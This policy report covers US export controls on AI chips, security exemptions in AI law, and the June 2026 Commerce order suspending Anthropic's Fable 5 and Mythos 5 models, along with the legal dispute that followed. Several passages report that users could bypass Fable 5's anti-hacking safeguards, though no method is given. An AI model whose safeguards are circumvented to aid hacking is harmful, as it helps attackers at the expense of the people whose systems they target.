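An appeal would have a real chance in the Fifth Circuit, whose judges split over citizen suits in a 2024 case against ExxonMobil. Eight judges joined an opinion warning that such suits could usurp the president's role as prosecutor. Seven saw no constitutional problem, but one of their three reasons was that the government supported that suit, and it opposes this one.

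### Are the exemptions expanding?

Critics often describe security exemptions for AI as a growing loophole. Tech Policy Press published a warning that the exclusions in the AI Act and Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe treaty had created "significant regulatory gaps". The legal texts only partly support this criticism.

| Regime | Earlier text | Text in December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
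| US rules on government AI | The 2020 order left out national security systems | M-25-21 leaves them out | None |
| US rules for the excluded systems | Public list of banned uses and minimum practices (2024) | General principles, with details left to later documents | Fewer published limits |
| British freedom of information law | Absolute exemption for listed security bodies (2000) | The same, with the AI Security Institute not on the list | None for the institute |
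| British data protection law for police | Limited security exemption (2018) | Exemption from most duties (2025) | Wider |
| Council of Europe treaties, national security | Exceptions must be necessary, with independent review (2018 data treaty) | No duty to apply the AI treaty | Wider, though the treaties cover different subjects |
| Council of Europe treaties, defence | Outside the organisation's work (1949) | Outside the AI treaty | None |
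| US Clean Air Act | Presidential exemptions with conditions | The same | None; the court refused to add one |

The choice of starting date affects some of these results. Britain's police had a narrower exemption in 2018 than under the 1998 law, which gave every organisation a broad national security exemption. The 2025 Act restored much of what the police had lost. The EU exclusion grew between the Commission's first draft and the final text.

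An exemption in a new law doesn't necessarily give an agency more freedom. An intelligence service excluded from the AI Act has the same legal duties it had before the Act. Legislatures write more exemptions as they pass more AI laws, so the number of exemptions would grow even if no agency had gained any freedom. The American case is different because NSPM-11 withdrew published limits that had applied to agencies since 2024.

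The stronger evidence of expansion is in how governments use security arguments rather than in the statutes. In the summer of 2026 officials cited national security both to restrict access to Anthropic's most capable models and to protect xAI's power supply, a contrast that the law firm Jones Walker drew on Mondaq. European governments have cited national security to block scrutiny of welfare software. Serbia refused to let its equality commissioner examine the algorithm behind its social benefits, and in 2018 Spain refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Spain's Supreme Court rejected the security argument in 2025 and ordered the government to provide access to the code.

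## Exceptions and licences in United States chip controls

American controls on AI chips put nobody outside the law, unlike the AI Act, which excludes intelligence services. The controls prohibit sales broadly but permit many through licences and licence exceptions. BIS has widened the prohibitions several times since 2022, usually adding new exceptions at the same time. By late 2026 a company's access to a chip depended on what the chip could do, where the company's parent had its headquarters, and how trade talks with China were going.

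### From the October 2022 controls to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and some of the machines that make them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The stated aim was military, and BIS said in a later press release that the controls restricted China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

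These controls depend on technical thresholds that sellers can design around. The 2022 rule covered chips based on both their computing performance and how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023 and added a limit on performance density to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining many smaller ones.

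The same update extended the licence requirement to about forty countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam, because chips might reach China through them. BIS would presume approval for many of these countries, but denial for Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The requirement also covered any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country.

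The wider rule let exporters send China some less powerful chips that were not meant for data centres if they notified BIS and waited 25 days for its answer. From April 2024 they could send such chips to most of the other controlled countries without notice, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024). BIS also issued temporary general licences for some work done on behalf of companies based in less sensitive countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

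The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but lifted or eased that requirement for most countries. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries, of which the first was exempt, the second could expect approval, and the third, which included China, could expect refusal. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

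For some orders, buyers in favoured countries such as Britain or Japan had to certify that they would not move the chips, or rent out access to them, outside the favoured group, according to a summary on JD Supra. Biden's rule already gave an advantage to companies with headquarters in the favoured countries, which could apply for "universal" status and build data centres around the world under a single authorisation. The alternative, "national" status, came with limits on total computing power, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*.

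Companies did not have to comply fully with the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but it left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. During that time, the non-enforcement announcement was the widest exemption in the system. The rule was also meant to limit Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and BIS did not replace that part until November 2026.

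### Licences for a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with the export limits then in force. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In July the administration reversed its position. Five senior Democratic senators complained to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that only three months earlier officials had treated Chinese access to such chips as a serious security risk, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s AI Chip Sales to China*. In August the government sought 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Later that month Nvidia told investors that no published regulation required the payment.

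A licence condition normally reduces a risk, for example by forbidding resale. Taking a share of the revenue does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese armed forces. The administration could have argued that its April assessment was mistaken, but then it would have had no security reason to ask for the money.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more capable chip, and that the government would take 25%. He said the policy would protect national security and create American jobs, and that Xi Jinping had "responded positively", according to Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025). The permission did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

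This time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). From 15 January, it moved the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS justified the change by the need to maintain American technological superiority, and expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

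Some conditions limit what China can gain. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Other conditions protect American buyers. The exports must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make comparable or better chips for American users. These protections are closer to industrial policy, though BIS argues that they also keep China's computing capacity from overtaking America's.

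The government collects its 25% as an import duty. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes, travel through the United States for inspection and incur the duty there before going on to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes this route. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that have passed through American territory.

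The January rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. Alibaba might therefore be allowed to receive H200s in Hangzhou, but probably not at its own data centre in Malaysia.

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for up to 75,000 chips each. The buyers then held back, following guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use Chinese chips. Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, while about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not say why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*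 adds that the company was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls.

### The ownership rule

Until September 2025 the restrictions on BIS's Entity List applied only to the organisations it named. The Affiliates Rule extended them to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations. The data company WireScreen estimated that this brought about 20,000 more Chinese firms under American restrictions, according to Newsmax's *Top Democrats Slam Trump for Delaying Export Curbs on China* (2025).

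The Affiliates Rule lasted about six weeks. Trump agreed with Xi to suspend it for a year, and in exchange Beijing suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earths, minerals needed for many high-tech products. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also ends. It gave no substantive reason, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out.

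Eight Democratic senators, including the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked Trump in November 2025 to stop using export controls "as a bargaining chip". They warned that the suspension put advanced American computing technology at risk. The chip rules already covered any company with a Chinese parent, so the suspension mattered less for the best AI chips than for other controlled goods, which a listed firm's subsidiaries could once again buy more easily.

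### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. To close that route, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, before taking public comments. According to the bureau's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

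The first new requirement applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. As before, a company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

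According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over linked sites or by renting them to a firm elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese client. An operator that takes on a large Chinese customer, even years after buying the chips, needs a licence at that point, and operators that already have such customers must obtain one by mid-February 2027. If a data centre will not explain how it screens its customers, BIS will presume that the seller knew who they were, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

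BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it presumes denial for direct sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China, so under the rules renting is still easier than buying. That advantage disappears if Chinese companies use more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS now says an older control has always covered that arrangement. It usually presumes denial under that control, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

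The second requirement is that sellers obtain a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paper *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

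The rule has two main exceptions. The five-country requirement does not apply to chips going to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The worldwide requirement does not apply to computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, for example on a shopping site. The rule also deleted the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its country tiers and its control on model weights.

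### One order of chips in Malaysia

Suppose two companies each order 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips for a data centre in Malaysia. One is owned by an American company and the other by Malaysian shareholders. Both intend to rent the chips to Malaysian hospitals and banks.

The American-owned operator needs no licence. The seller files a report by the first business day of the following month, naming the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users and the type, quantity and performance of the chips. For the Malaysian-owned operator, the seller must apply to BIS and wait for a decision. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will weigh the effect on American national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of Malaysia's export controls and Malaysia's cooperation on enforcement, the last two of which the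 operator cannot control.

The result changes with the customer.

| Use of the chips | American-owned operator | Malaysian-owned operator |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian hospitals and banks | No licence; monthly report | Licence, because the chips go to Malaysia |
| 500 chips for a Chinese company training a model | No licence; monthly report | Licence, because the chips go to Malaysia |
| 800 chips for a Chinese company training a model | Licence, because of the Chinese customer | Licence on both grounds |
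| 800 chips for a Chinese retailer, only to recommend products | No licence; monthly report and a filing on the recommender system | Licence, because the chips go to Malaysia; filing on the recommender system |

The American-owned operator can thus rent 500 chips to a Chinese AI company without a licence, while its competitor needs a licence to serve a hospital in Kuala Lumpur. This is odd if the purpose is to keep computing power from China, but it makes more sense if BIS mainly fears that somebody will smuggle the chips out of the building, since an American parent company has more to lose in an American court if that happens.

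### Who benefits from the exceptions

BIS does not offer that argument in the rule's summary, where it gives a reason for licensing sales to the five countries but none for sparing American companies. The location of a company's headquarters is also only a rough guide to whether it obeys the rules. In 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports after selling to an alias of a Chinese military university, and paid $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. In February 2026 the American firm Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of chip-making equipment, as Miller & Chevalier recount. These cases show that the United States can enforce its rules against American companies, but it also did so against the German company Bosch, which paid about $36 million.

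US chip controls could give American data centre operators a commercial advantage in Singapore. "Two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules", the economist Ramkishen Rajan told The Business Times, in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Singtel, a Singaporean telecoms company, now expects to need American licences for its AI computing service, which mostly serves Singapore's public sector and research agencies. It expects the effect to be minimal, partly because two-thirds of the service's capacity is already in place. Digital Realty, an American operator in Singapore, said it might have a better operating advantage.

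Malaysia has approved 117 data centres, of which 55 are operating. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* reports that companies with American headquarters account for only about 30% of the electricity supply that Malaysian data centres had contracted by June, so much of the planned growth may depend on licences. Malaysia's second finance minister has played down the effect. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports a worst-case estimate from CIMB Bank that Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower.

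The recommender exception mainly benefits Chinese online retailers and social media companies, the data centres that rent to them, and the American firms that sell the chips. BIS gives a reason for this exception, saying that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". A system qualifies only if it does nothing but rank, filter or suggest, so one that generates text, images or software is excluded. But the same chips can also train a language model, and BIS depends on filings to learn how they are used. The stated reason is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 law to force the sale of TikTok, which Congress passed partly because it feared Chinese influence over what the app recommends.

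BIS separately eased its rules for the UAE in July 2026, and sales involving only pre-approved organisations need no licence. Senator Elizabeth Warren says that G42, an Emirati AI company, benefits from the change, and points out that Emirati officials and entities had invested heavily in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. She has not shown that the investments led to the decision.

### Precise controls or bargaining tools?

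Officials can defend the exceptions as a way to target the controls more precisely. The Diffusion Rule required buyers in nearly every country to deal with BIS, while its replacement focuses on China and the places through which chips seem most likely to reach it. The suspicion of smuggling has some basis. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). But Malaysia's trade minister told Malaysiakini, in *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, that he had yet to see documents proving that data centre tenants there had re-exported chips.

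BIS has also said since 2023 that it wants to avoid disrupting business with close allies. The November rule partly conflicts with that aim, because chip designers in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" designers. As a result, the factories that make their most advanced chips now need an American licence unless BIS has approved the designer individually.

The argument for selling China the H200 is about market share. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's second-best chips have less reason to buy from Huawei. Beijing followed the same reasoning and discouraged the purchases, so the policy earned Nvidia some revenue but did little to keep China dependent on American chips. Supporters could reply that China would have promoted its own chips anyway.

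The ownership rule is the best evidence for the charge that the United States uses export controls to bargain. BIS introduced the rule as a security measure, Trump traded its suspension for rare earths, and the suspension expires on the same day as the truce. The H20 reversal and the revenue shares also support the charge. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm that advises exporters, also says that export controls are increasingly used as a tool of foreign policy rather than primarily of national security.

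The trade may still have served security. American manufacturers, including arms makers, need rare earths, so a president could reasonably judge that Beijing's restrictions on them were the greater danger. ECRA also allows such a trade, because it covers foreign policy as well as national security. But if officials can trade a control for something else, its existence is weak evidence of how dangerous they think the technology is.

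The November rule is harder to explain as a concession. BIS issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. If Trump had wanted only a smooth summit, he would have waited, though he might have wanted something to bargain with. The government also never granted Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China.

Warren gave a different explanation in a letter of 29 July 2026 to Lutnick and Kessler, arguing that BIS was barely functioning. She signed it alone, as the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), so it represents her view and not that of Congress. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. It processed 30,500 applications, about 20% below the average for 2019 to 2023, and added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the date of the letter. Warren also cites reports that the administration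 stopped BIS from listing more than a hundred companies it had flagged as security risks.

The average processing times cover all exports, not only chips, and slow processing alone does not show that anyone was bargaining. Warren blames the delays on staff losses and Kessler's personal review of applications, while Miller & Chevalier mention staff turnover and a long government shutdown. The blocked additions to the Entity List are better evidence of bargaining, since adding a name does not take nine months, but Warren's source for them is press reporting. By late November 2026 the government was blacklisting companies again, including several in South-east Asia.

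Slow licensing also makes every exception more valuable. Even if BIS approved every application from a Malaysian-owned data centre, but took 62 days over each, an American-owned operator next door that qualified for an exception would get its chips two months sooner.

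## Export restrictions imposed by private letter

The controls on AI chips are published regulations, but BIS can also restrict exports by writing privately to a single company. In June 2026 such a letter led the AI developer Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

### Rulemaking without notice, comment or court review

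One sentence of ECRA, in section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts BIS from parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 553, on notice and comment, and sections 701 to 706, on court review. A company that receives an order from BIS therefore cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge it in court, for example on the ground that the evidence does not support it.

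Earlier export controls had the same exemption. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described licensing decisions under the previous statute as final and unreviewable. Congress also declared in that statute that it wanted public participation in the regulations as far as practicable (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2000), but it left that declaration out of section 4821. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared cross-border trade a foreign affairs function, which takes it outside the ordinary notice-and-comment rules. A former official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that this was unlikely to change export control rules soon because they already had their own exemptions.

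Section 4821 leaves the Freedom of Information Act in place, but section 4820(h) of the same title requires BIS to withhold licences, applications and what it learns from them unless the commerce secretary decides that disclosure is in the national interest. Companies want much of this secrecy because an application names their customers and products. One committee in each house of Congress must receive advance notice of proposed changes to the regulations. A letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so it apparently does not require this notice.

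A company can still argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, but such cases are hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a textile maker in Xinjiang that BIS had put on its Entity List, because the company had not shown that BIS clearly overstepped its authority.

Because BIS need not invite comments, exporters relied on its technical advisory committees, panels of industry experts that hold public sessions. In 2025 BIS nearly eliminated those sessions. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* reports that they had lasted for hours as late as June but ran for less than a minute at each of the last five meetings. One in September lasted 36 seconds, and nobody in the audience could unmute their line. BIS planned to hold future sessions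 online, most of them for 15 minutes, and to require officials to get senior approval before giving updates.

The change followed a June meeting at which an employee mentioned an upcoming rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official until that year, said the only other established channel for this kind of dialogue was commenting on rules. Felice Laird, a consultant who had spoken at the sessions, questioned how much they had ever achieved, partly because BIS's leaders rarely attended.

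### How an is-informed letter works

An exporter may not know whether a particular sale is for a use that needs a licence, such as serving Chinese military intelligence. BIS can resolve this by sending the company an "is-informed" letter that names the product and the buyers or countries and states that the risk is unacceptable. The company needs a licence for those sales as soon as it receives the letter.

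BIS needs less agreement inside the government to send such a letter than to grant a licence. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive (S&P Global, 2026).

BIS has sent these letters to chip makers since at least August 2022, when it told Nvidia that sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China needed a licence, effective immediately. The public controls on AI chips followed six weeks later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that letters have often come before broader public restrictions. Some never lead to a public rule. In May 2025 BIS wrote to makers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, to restrict their sales to China, and it withdrew the restrictions in early July after a trade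 deal with Beijing.

The public knows about these letters mainly because the recipients were listed companies that had to warn their investors. A privately owned company can keep a letter secret, so nobody outside the government can say how many BIS has sent.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

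Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House on Thursday that users could get around Fable's safeguards, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based largely on unnamed officials. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback, according to a person familiar with its discussions. By Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were discussing what to do. Officials tried over several tense calls to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily.

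Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter required a licence to provide either model to any destination in the world "or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times reprint of a Bloomberg story. In export law, "foreign person" also covers organisations formed abroad. The order therefore applied to a hospital in Lyon, a Canadian student in Ohio and Anthropic's own engineers on work visas. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

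Americans could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and within hours it disabled the models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic announced the order that evening, and the government published nothing. Reuters saw a copy of the letter on Monday, and Bloomberg published it on Tuesday 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter included the laws Lutnick had cited and his stated fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He gave no evidence for that fear. The letter was apparently not classified, so the public learned its contents within four days, but the assessment behind it remained secret.

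### The government's account and Anthropic's

Officials describe the order as a last resort. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had demonstrated a bypass that could make a "cyber weapon" work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put a consumer product before safety. In the Fox Business report *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official also blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. In July, Kessler denied that a phone call had decided the matter and said Commerce had evaluated the risks of spreading the model.

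Some officials were also worried about China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* tied the order to a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had already gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which organisation this was, how it had got in or how the White House knew.

Anthropic says the bypass was narrow and minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said that it had received only verbal evidence and that the software weaknesses the model found were simple and already known. It said it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, and nobody had found a general way to bypass them. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, so applying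 the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release.

Both sides accept that users could get around some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how much this allowed people to do. Anthropic has published more evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers and says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same findings. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. The tests also do not address the fear that one gap in the safeguards around such a capable model might lead to others. Neither of the company's statements mentions the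 request to withdraw the model voluntarily, which is central to the government's account.

The government has not released its evidence. When House members asked Kessler who had analysed the risk, he pointed to the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since a strong safeguard can still fail in places. The White House had told the centre that month to stop publishing its assessments of models, so outsiders cannot find out what its testers thought on 12 June.

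Some people suspected that the order was revenge against Anthropic. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk, and Fortune (2026) describes growing animosity towards it among the president's technology officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose such controls on other models with similar hacking ability. Two weeks later, however, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model too, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Security agencies had also been uneasy, before the order, about Anthropic's decision to give more companies access to Mythos. Officials may well have been motivated by both revenge and security concerns, and they decided so quickly that there is little evidence for separating the two.

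### How access came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day after the shutdown. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions, because people who defend computer systems had also lost a tool. Lutnick had explained in his letter how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic and the government settled the matter through talks in 18 days, less than a third of the average time BIS took to decide on a licence in 2025.

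On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back, according to Bove's Fortune article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June a third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

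| Date in 2026 | Who needed a licence to receive the models | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Nobody | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Foreign persons anywhere | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Foreign persons, except, for Mythos 5, those on the list and the foreign staff of Anthropic and listed organisations | Nobody | Over 100 American companies and agencies |
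| 1 July | Nobody | The public | Approved American organisations, with other partners to follow |

Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, returned five days before Fable, the public version. This makes sense if the government cared mostly about who was using a model, since it could approve Mythos users one by one but could not do so for Fable. The June order began with a procedural exemption, because Commerce wrote a rule for one company without notice or comment. The annex then added a discretionary exemption, which let Commerce choose the beneficiaries.

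In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own, longer list includes giving government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas related to national security, along with their safeguards, and assigning its own staff to work with them. Anthropic promised to provide computing power for government research and share its reports on hackers before publication. It had also built a new filter that stopped the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but wrongly blocked ordinary programming requests more often.

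Several of these promises extended work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, so it is hard to say how much the letter added. The promises bind only Anthropic and are not in any regulation. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, but he did not define the term.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of ECRA, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the ECRA power before.

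The first provision fits the order poorly, because it concerns a handful of countries and the order covered the whole world. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce could reply that an online service cannot tell a Chinese intelligence officer from a customer in Toronto. That would explain the order's breadth, but it would also justify the same order against almost any capable AI service.

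The second provision arguably fits better, because Congress listed a notice to a single company as an example of an interim control. But interim controls are for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Kessler told Congress that the June letter had no interagency review and did not need one. He may be right about is-informed letters in general but wrong about those that rely on this provision.

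Both provisions also depend on Anthropic having exported something. A foreign customer who downloaded the model's weights would clearly receive technology, but Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and receive answers as with any online service. For people inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only if the company releases technology or source code to them.

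BIS's past statements count against treating such use as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from them. Mayer Brown adds that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying code or technology, is not an export. Those opinions were still on BIS's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power, although legislators sometimes write a law merely to remove doubt.

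The government's best argument is that a user can extract some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying its models this way. But a user can also extract some of a compiled program's abilities without seeing its source code, and the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs.

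Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers another theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so if a model's answer contained such information, for instance about controlled hacking tools, the answer itself could be the export. This theory avoids the problem of the weights, because the user certainly receives the answer, but it would justify restricting only dangerous answers, not every conversation with the model. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular kind of output. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign use makes sense only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests were not good enough, a point on which the company and the government disagreed.

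Just Security published its analysis before the text of the letter was known. It described the tool as familiar but its breadth as unprecedented, and guessed that Commerce was relying on its powers over weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein, also writing before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework plausible on its face, unlike that of the Pentagon's designation, but found the facts unclear. The essay in the Harvard Law Review, written with access to the letter, calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain" and judges that sanctions law would have given Commerce an even weaker basis.

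The later analysis is the most persuasive on the use of models inside the United States. An order covering only the weights would have been much easier to defend, though it would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom were needed to repair the safeguards. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally left emerging technologies out of the deemed-export rule because including them would harm American business. BIS's own November rule on Chinese use of foreign data centres is also more conventional, since it requires a licence to ship the chips and does not treat renting computing power as an export in itself.

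### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*). It had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA. It also argued that the models were "informational materials", which the law on emergency economic powers protects from such bans. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

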